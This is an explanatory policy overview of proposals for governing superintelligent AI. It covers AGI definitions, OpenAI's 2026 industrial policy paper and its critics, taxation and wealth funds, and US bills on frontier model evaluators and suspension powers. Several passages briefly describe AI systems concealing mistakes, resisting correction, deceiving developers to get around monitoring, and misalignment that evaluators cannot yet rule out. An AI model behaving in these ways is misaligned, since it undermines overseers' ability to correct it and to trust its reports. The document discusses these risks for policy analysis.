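# Institutions and economic arrangements for governing superintelligent AI

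## What these proposals are meant to solve

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built such a system, but several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are openly working towards one. Economists, research institutes and the developers themselves have proposed what governments should do before one is built. Their plans concern who may build these systems, who checks them, and who receives the income they produce.

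Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's 2018 definition, which Korinek and Lockwood quote in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), is similar: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions are stricter. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) reserves the term for AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026, requires AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

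In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have never agreed on one, so any law or treaty that takes effect "when AGI arrives" needs someone to declare the date. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that to a committee of experts.

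*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists several ways AGI could lead to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among many AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its successor. Recursive self-improvement is, or should be, governments' greatest concern, because it could leave very little time between AGI and superintelligence.

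### Why product regulation looks too small

Governments already regulate dangerous products. Agencies test drugs before sale, manufacturers recall faulty cars, and courts award damages to the injured. These measures assume that the harm comes from a product in customers' hands, that the maker can withdraw it, and that money can more or less compensate for the loss.

Product law fits frontier models badly because a model can do damage before anyone sells it, if a thief copies its weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) or if the developer uses it internally to build something more powerful. Because nobody can recall copied weights, Forethought's draft treaty counts a model as secure only if even a state-level cyberattack could not steal it. That standard is closer to how governments guard weapons designs than to consumer protection. Product law also does not cover a model that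 works exactly as advertised and replaces most paid work.

### Four problems

Loss of control is the problem most specific to AI. Developers train models rather than program their behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably confirm how a model will behave in circumstances they did not test. With a weak system, they can correct mistakes as they appear. A system more capable than its overseers might conceal its mistakes or resist correction, and if it designed its successors, they could inherit its faults. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), the institute's launch essay lists "loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a potential danger and treats cyberattacks and biological risks as current ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also distinguishes present from future risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated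 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low.

More time would help with that, but racing leaves less of it. A developer that tests for another six months loses ground to a rival that does not, and states that fear falling behind each other have the same reason to hurry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 12 September 2026 that the industry must slow down. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the idea of slowing releases without pausing them "worth considering". Forethought puts great value on even a few months' pause at the right moment. But a company that slows down alone mostly just falls behind. Many of the proposals therefore involve a regulator or a treaty, because each participant needs some assurance that the others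 will slow down too.

The proposals are also meant to prevent concentration of power. Rulers and company heads have always needed other people, who can refuse, to carry out their orders. Superintelligent systems could make most of those people unnecessary. For this reason, Forethought wants to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, and names an AI-enabled dictatorship as the danger. Formal safeguards can fail well before superintelligence exists. In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which was the company's largest funder but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

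The remedies for racing between developers and for concentrated power conflict. A single project with a monopoly has no rivals to race, but whoever runs it holds more power than any one of several competing developers would. Forethought compares an international project with regulated private companies and lists concentration and abuse of power among the international project's drawbacks.

The loss of wages would be a problem even if every AI system were safe and obedient. Most households live on wages, and governments in rich countries raise most of their revenue by taxing them. If machines can do virtually all valuable work, employers have little reason to hire people. Korinek and Lockwood expect labour's share of national income to fall and inequality to rise during the transition, although they allow that demand for some human-made goods and services might survive. They note that many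 experts, but not all, predict large-scale displacement of workers.

### Why oversight and money come together

The first three problems seem to belong to security policy and the last to economics. Ownership connects them. In Forethought's plan for a joint international project, the United States would hold 52% of the shares, and votes would follow shares. Suppose the project paid out $100 billion in profit one year. The United States would collect $52 billion of it, and the same holding would let it carry, alone, any decision that needed only a simple majority. Other countries that wanted more of the money would have to ask for shares, and with the shares would come votes. (Forethought adds a higher threshold for the gravest decisions, so that the majority owner cannot settle those alone.)

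Shares of this kind are equity, which is part-ownership of an enterprise, with a claim on its profits and usually a vote on how it is run. A dividend is a payment to the owners out of those profits. Writers on AI policy also use "dividend" for a payment to every citizen from a state-owned fund, which differs from a payment to owners unless citizens have an enforceable claim on the fund.

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages, and the rest, the capital share, goes to owners. Korinek and Lockwood use a standard model of production in which output is

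Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, A is the general level of productivity, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When employers compete for workers, the wage for each hour of work equals what that hour adds to output, and total wages come to (1−α) · Y, making the labour share 1−α. If α is 0.4, workers receive 60 cents of every dollar produced. If AI pushes α up to 0.95, they receive 5 cents. A 30% tax on wages would raise 18% of national output in the first case and 1.5% in the second, so a shift to AI labour threatens public budgets as well as household ones.

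Economists divide what owners receive into two parts. The normal return is the minimum an investor must expect, allowing for risk, to invest. Economic rent is anything above that. If a company will build a $10 billion data centre only for a profit of at least $800 million a year, and the centre earns $2 billion, then $800 million is normal return and $1.2 billion is rent. Taxing only the rent does not change the decision to build, but a tax that cuts into the $800 million means fewer data centres. Rent and normal return are hard to tell apart. Korinek and Lockwood warn that a tax authority could mistake a very large profit for rent when it was the reward for a gamble that most investors lost.

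### How near it is

The best public evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating research there, with access to about fifteen employees and to internal data on performance, staffing and compute (the computing work used to train and run models). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

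The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders must therefore take the central finding partly on trust, and METR had access only because Anthropic granted it.

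Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, drew out its implications in a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In Cotra's argument, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. After allowing for easy ideas running out, Cotra estimates a gain of roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. If faster research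 keeps speeding up further research, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. However, because the labour figure is a square, it is very sensitive to the starting estimate, and beginning from 1.4 instead of 2 would make it much smaller.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects a doubling of progress attributable to AI. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

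Other METR results from the same month count against a straight extrapolation. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. A computer cannot check a choice of research direction in this way, and a self-improving system would have to make such choices well.

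Even so, forecasts from the laboratories put AGI only a few years away. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Legg, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He sets a high bar for AGI, which is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Legg thinks it premature to say that AGI has arrived, but he, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google wrote in their launch essay that they expect the remaining gaps to close "soon".

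These men have products to sell, so it is reasonable to discount what they say. How much to discount it depends on their track record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This record covers progress toward AGI and is not direct evidence about forecasts of superintelligence, for which nobody has a track record.

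### An objection to the whole framing

Some scholars think that focusing on superintelligence is itself a mistake. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, made this case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He argues that the people who warn loudest about superintelligence are the people building it, and that the warnings serve their interests. In his account, the warnings make executives look like reluctant guardians of humanity who need enormous investment, light regulation and the authority to decide. Meanwhile, attention shifts away from people whom AI harms now, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is timed by an algorithm, or content moderators, many of them in poorer countries, who have to view violent material. He also argues that a public that believes AGI is coming regardless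 stops asking whether anyone should build it.

O'Sullivan also points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That is now the weakest part of his case, given the pace of AI progress in 2026. As he notes, his political argument does not depend on it, because how society distributes technological power is a choice whether or not superintelligence arrives. If anything, Anthropic's redactions support that argument, since the company decides how much the public may learn about how fast it is moving. OpenAI's publication of its own policy proposals in April 2026 supports it too.

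He overreaches when he treats concern about superintelligence as a way of avoiding regulation. Several of the plans would severely restrict the developers, and his own remedies overlap with theirs. He suggests public or cooperative ownership of key computing resources, proof of safety before deployment, and international limits on the most dangerous research. A fair test to take from his essay is whether a proposal makes the companies more or less answerable to the public.

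Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, raises a different objection. He told a Harvard audience in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. He thinks that setting AI apart from people makes it both dangerous and unproductive (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025).

### The kinds of arrangement

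Some proposals aim to control AI, and the most familiar of these is a national regulator with the power to stop a model within one country. Internationally, a standards forum would agree on common tests but have no right to inspect anyone, while an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have that right. A treaty could ban building superintelligence, but it would do little without verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying. A joint project would place the most advanced AI in one organisation owned by several states. Other proposals deal with income. Governments could tax AI, for instance with a token tax, a charge on the use of a model when its output is sold. They could also buy shares through a public wealth fund and spend the returns on citizens or public services, or give shares directly to each citizen, which economists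 call universal basic capital. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, would still need funding from one of these sources. Companies could also sign a windfall clause, promising in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Most of the taxes and funds would benefit residents of the few countries where the AI companies are based, so other proposals deal with sharing between countries.

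## OpenAI's 2026 policy paper and its critics

Many of these arrangements appear together in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper that OpenAI published on 6 April 2026. Industrial policy usually means government support for chosen industries, but OpenAI uses the phrase for nearly anything a government might do to prepare for superintelligence, from taxing capital to planning for a model that nobody can control. Altman compared the ideas to the New Deal, the United States' 1930s programme of labour laws, public works and social insurance. Critics responded the same day, and much of their criticism was about OpenAI itself.

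### The proposals

In a newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI sorted the proposals into eleven about the economy and nine about safety.

The economic proposals respond to the risk that a shrinking labour share of income will erode payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and other US programmes. OpenAI suggests relying more on taxes on capital, including the capital gains of the richest, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns". It also suggests a credit for firms that keep and retrain their workers, and perhaps a tax on automated labour. A Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen.

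Employers would also share their savings from AI through what OpenAI calls "efficiency dividends", by putting more into workers' pensions or healthcare or by shortening their week. Governments would encourage employers and unions to run fixed-term trials of a 32-hour, four-day week at full pay. The trials would "hold output and service levels constant", according to the passage quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, to test whether workers can produce as much in fewer hours. The hours saved would then become a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or both.

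Safety nets would expand automatically. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* reports that governments would track unemployment and signs of job losses in particular regions and industries in real time. They would also set thresholds in advance. With a hypothetical threshold of 7% unemployment, cash payments, training and wage insurance (which covers part of the gap when someone has to take a worse-paid job) would grow without a new vote once the rate passed 7%, and shrink again when it fell.

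The other economic proposals would give workers a formal say in how employers use AI, help them start businesses with it, let them carry benefits from job to job, and support care work. OpenAI also wants governments to treat access to AI as essential infrastructure, build AI-enabled laboratories, and help expand the electricity grid.

On safety, OpenAI proposes audits before and after release for a small number of models that could threaten national security. Companies would report failures, misuse and near misses to the authorities. Containment playbooks would set out who does what if a dangerous model is already in circulation. A network of national AI institutes would share information about risks, coordinate evaluations and respond to crises together. The other safety proposals cover tools against cyber and biological misuse, ways to trace AI outputs, company governance, limits on governments'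 own use of AI, and public input into how models behave.

### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI gives no tax rates, although Altman had elsewhere suggested an annual levy of 2.5% on the value of large companies, payable in shares. OpenAI also gives no timetable and doesn't say how large the fund would be or who would run it. It says only that governments and the industry should decide together where the fund's first money comes from.

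OpenAI defends the paper as a starting point, and its launch page (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine or challenge them. That is a fair reason to leave tax rates to legislatures, but OpenAI can decide what it would itself contribute without a legislature, so it is a poor reason for leaving that out.

### The conflict of interest

Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who formerly led AI policy at a United Nations technology office, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate. She said in Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) that the proposals would leave the company with "significant freedom under constraints it has largely helped define". She worried that OpenAI, which had started the conversation, might also decide its outcome. But she did not want anyone to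 dismiss the paper. She thought OpenAI was right that governments are behind, and that most of them still treat AI as a technology problem when it is a change in the structure of the economy.

OpenAI's interest in its own proposals does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to examine them closely. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) looks at who would be paid. A "Right to AI" could have governments subsidise access to the kind of product OpenAI sells, and the grid proposal includes public credits and subsidies for the power that data centres need. The wealth fund would also tie social programmes to the AI industry's success. Other proposals, including higher corporate taxes and compulsory audits, would cost OpenAI money. Still, OpenAI's paper is more definite about the grid and the four-day week, where taxpayers and other employers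 would bear much of the cost, than about taxes on AI profits.

Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official who teaches law at the College of Europe, found nothing in OpenAI's paper on antitrust enforcement, data privacy or compulsory disclosure of data centres' energy and water use (Nemitz, *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, 2026). OpenAI partly filled the last gap in June, when it supported transparency about water and electricity, with exceptions for commercially sensitive information. According to Nemitz, Microsoft and Google had already used business confidentiality to justify giving Dutch authorities blank forms or no data.

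Nemitz also accuses OpenAI of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it. He suspects that requiring audits and containment plans would keep out competitors, because only rich companies could afford to comply. OpenAI anticipated the charge and wrote that governments should regulate, but "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture".

One weakness of the moat argument is that OpenAI wants the strictest controls only for the most capable models, which small companies do not build. The cost of compliance would therefore fall on OpenAI and its largest rivals. Nemitz also objects to exempting less capable models, but the same rule can hardly both crush small competitors and exempt them. It could still hurt a company about to reach the frontier. A likelier form of capture is that OpenAI would help write rules it can satisfy without changing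 much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator proposed in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation could not block a model's release, which gives some grounds for that suspicion.

Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, takes a kinder view. He expects technology companies to act in their own interest, but he thinks people should support them when they are right, as he believes Anthropic was when it resisted the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, he calls OpenAI's paper "more visionary and comprehensive" than anything from public policymakers. The praise partly reflects the weakness of policymakers' own proposals, for which Gardels blames politicians. He concludes, much as Velasco does, that elected politicians should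 take over the ideas and turn them into policy.

### Old ideas without mechanisms

Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI, told Goldman that participants in nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024 had already said all of this. She objected that the paper named solutions without explaining how to put them into practice, though she did not think the ideas were wrong.

The age of the ideas is a weak objection in itself. Nick Vincent, who welcomed the paper in a blog post on the day it appeared, pointed out that older ideas come with past policy work and even some evidence. In one case, though, the evidence is against OpenAI's proposal. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, found "a solid foundation of redistributive ideas" in the paper but objected to temporary help for workers hit by "industry-specific displacement". Its response, *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*,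 compares this help to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, whose eligibility rules kept too many people out.

Anyone who has to prove that AI took their job would face the same difficulty, probably to a greater degree. A firm that dismisses fifty clerks may have bought new software, lost a client and closed an office in the same year. Nobody has to establish the cause if help depends on general unemployment, but if it depends on displacement in one industry, someone must decide which workers AI displaced. OpenAI lists both kinds of measure, and the choice between them could decide whether the programme works, which supports Feliz's complaint. Taxes on AI raise a similar problem because, as Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* notes, it is hard to measure the value AI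 adds when people and machines do a job together.

The comparison with the New Deal makes the lack of mechanisms more obvious. Nemitz notes that the New Deal used law to set minimum wages and maximum hours and to give workers bargaining rights, despite fierce resistance from business. OpenAI would only encourage employers to try a shorter week. He contrasts this with the German car industry's 35-hour week, which rests on binding agreements between unions and employers.

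### The lobbying record

OpenAI had also opposed rules much like the ones it was now recommending. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. It would have required outside audits, incident reports, safety protocols before release and whistleblower protections, and created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Salvaggio compares these provisions with the audits, incident reporting and "Right to AI" in the 2026 paper. OpenAI argued that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did.

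Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected less to the bill's aims than to regulation by a state or to details of the bill, which included liability for catastrophic harm. In 2026, OpenAI supported another state bill, SB 3444, which the blogger jeanne-s describes as protecting AI laboratories from liability if their systems cause critical harm. So the company may sincerely accept audits and reports while opposing legal liability.

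OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules is harder to believe. jeanne-s calls it unfalsifiable, because a company can respond to every concrete bill by asking for a better one. The EU's AI Act offers a test because it applies one set of rules across the whole bloc, yet Altman threatened to leave the EU if OpenAI could not comply. Nemitz also cites an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that OpenAI and other companies had weakened the Act's code of practice. OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign the code, but if the investigators are right, signing a code it had helped weaken was not much of a concession.

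Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, accuses OpenAI of trying to intimidate opponents during the debate over SB 53, California's later transparency law, and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode. Even so, he told Goldman that the April paper was "a real improvement" and praised its proposals for audits, incident reporting and limits on government use of AI.

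Calvin also objected to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) whose largest donor was Brockman, OpenAI's president. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. A rival network, Public First, says it wants tighter rules, and its donors include Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores in a single primary. Bores lost the primary in June.

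OpenAI responds in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to any super PAC, that it does not direct Leading the Future, and that Brockman and his wife gave as private citizens. This separates the company's money from its president's but does less to separate their politics. Goldman reports that people also see Chris Lehane, who heads the OpenAI team that wrote the April paper, as a force behind the super PAC.

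### "Regulatory nihilism"

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, drew the harshest conclusion, calling the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that the proposals would change society fundamentally and will not happen without heavy political work. On this reading, a company can point to a grand plan that nobody will enact while it resists the modest bill that legislators are debating. Leicht said that in a better version, the AI industry would put its political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda. OpenAI's conduct since April can be judged by that standard.

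OpenAI did fund more work on its ideas. It received more than 400 responses, and its *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) asked applicants to name a proposal they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". In August the company chose fourteen projects, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models, with results due in 2027 (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Several address what Feliz found missing. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an AI economy, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes, so workers might not have to prove why they lost their jobs.

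Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the recipients span the political spectrum. They also include the Institute for Security and Technology, which had criticised the June blueprint. This makes it harder to argue that OpenAI funds only its allies, but it also means that OpenAI now funds some of the people who assess it. The sums are modest. Koh (2026) reported in *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* that a Singapore team building a tool to predict how households respond to cash handouts will get $100,000, half of it in credits.

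OpenAI's position on safety laws changed more. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, it backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but asked that an eventual federal framework override state laws on the same risks. In July, Lehane still warned of "policy creep" and a patchwork of state rules (Lehane, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). By 9 September, he was calling for mandatory national safety requirements and had endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots, and gene synthesis. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of these before and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only the governor's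 decision to sign them. Even so, OpenAI was asking Congress to pass binding rules before it adjourned, which is not regulatory nihilism, at least on safety.

The industry's political funding also declined, though not obviously out of conviction. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from employees. By 26 October, the super PAC had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and still held $34 million across its network, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The observers Sledge interviewed thought the industry had noticed how much voters disliked it.

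Leicht's criticism holds up better for the economic half of the paper. In its June agenda, OpenAI promised to work with policymakers on plans that "contemplate" portable benefits, new taxes, public wealth funds and wider safety nets, but none of the bills it endorsed there or in September would create any of them. The fourteen grants total at most $2 million, less than a tenth of Brockman's first gift to Leading the Future.

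## National regulators and the power to stop a model

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress for binding safety rules. They disagree with each other, and with the main bill, over how much power those rules should give the government. Any national regime must specify which developers it covers, what they must disclose, who tests their models and reads the results, and who may stop a model that looks dangerous.

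OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (3 June 2026) proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, the main federal institution for frontier safety. CAISI would operate within a national framework based on what state safety laws already have in common.

The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have the government license private evaluators and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

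Anthropic circulated a rival draft on Capitol Hill, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that under this draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything.

Amodei has also argued for rules closer to those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines may fly it, and none of the other three plans requires this kind of prior approval.

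| | OpenAI's blueprint | Main House bill | Anthropic's draft | Licensing as in aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Chiefly CAISI | Private evaluators with a government licence | Private evaluators that certify themselves | The regulator, or testers it accepts |
| Who can stop a model | Not the evaluator | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The regulator |
| If officials do nothing | The developer may release | The developer may release | The developer may release | The developer may not release |

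### Which developers the rules reach

The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the company. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers would need continuous outside evaluation.

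A company counts as large or very large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a secret attempt at superintelligence and sold nothing would be neither. It would have to report serious incidents and obey an emergency order, but it would not be subject to the audits or the evaluators. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would have covered it. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the House figure, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue *or* more than $1 billion in research spending.

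The House bill would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. This rule makes sense if ordinary companies will soon be training harmless models with 10²⁶ operations. But better algorithms might let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model, and officials could not lower the thresholds to cover it. That risk is greater if Cotra is right about how fast algorithms are improving.

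### What they disclose, and to whom

A large developer would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. Any frontier developer, whatever its size, would publish a report with each new model, including the results of its risk assessments. It would also have 72 hours to tell Commerce about a serious incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

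Large developers would also send Commerce a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This is one of the bill's better features, because internal use carries risks that product law misses.

Developers could redact trade secrets and security details from public versions if they explained why, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could see the full text. State attorneys general could request incident reports and evaluations, and could sue over violations.

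Under the bill, a large developer could not build or run a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it.

### The dispute over licensed evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". This evaluator could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the findings first. The developer would then have fourteen days to say what it would fix, and the evaluator would have seven more to judge whether the proposed fixes were enough.

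The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, and nobody can yet measure the benefits or the risk with much confidence.

Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule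 doesn't meet Bullock's objection, because a laboratory can still reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again.

Licensing under the House bill would reduce this problem but not remove it, because developers would still choose their evaluators. An evaluator could lose its licence if it approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected. That threat would have to be the main deterrent against lax evaluation, because the bill shields evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Licensing could also be abused politically, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences, and an administration hostile to a developer could put pressure on its evaluator.

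Government testing, as OpenAI proposes, would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. But the Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI lists duties without saying what must be in place to carry them out. For example, Congress can order CAISI to evaluate severe risks, but the order achieves little until someone has devised tests that work. The House drafters seem to have moved away from CAISI. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have sent the evaluators' reports to CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The July bill sends them to the new Under Secretary instead.

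### What an outside evaluator can establish

METR has already done something close to this work at Anthropic. In October 2026 it published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

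METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving evaluators a legal right to unredacted records.

METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. So a skilled evaluator can catch a company overstating its precautions but cannot yet certify that a model is safe. An assurance based on a model's limited capabilities also stops being valid as those capabilities grow.

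This creates a difficulty for the House bill, which requires the Under Secretary to find, before licensing an evaluator, that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable protection against catastrophe. On a strict reading, perhaps no evaluator qualifies today. Because the duty to hire an evaluator begins only after the first licence is granted, a strict Under Secretary would postpone outside evaluation indefinitely. Applying the standard loosely would avoid that delay, but evaluators could then be licensed without showing that their plans provide the required protection.

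Even without delays, the first report could come about two years after the bill becomes law. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the Under Secretary licensed a capable evaluator the same day, the largest developers would have until late August 2028 to hire one. The first report could take another six months, until late February 2029, and Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

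### Who may stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary judgement that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step in an emergency.

The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have thirty days to decide. The Secretary would run the hearing or choose the officer who did. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. Within that time, the Secretary could make a full written finding and replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, which could be renewed on fresh findings. One order of each kind could keep a model off for 135 days. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order, and could overturn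 a final one only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

Anthropic's draft sets almost the same threshold of harm as the House bill, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft puts the burden of persuasion on Commerce. Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, Hashim reports. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, of Encode, points out that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A dangerous model would stay available during the court case under Anthropic's draft, but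 not under the House bill.

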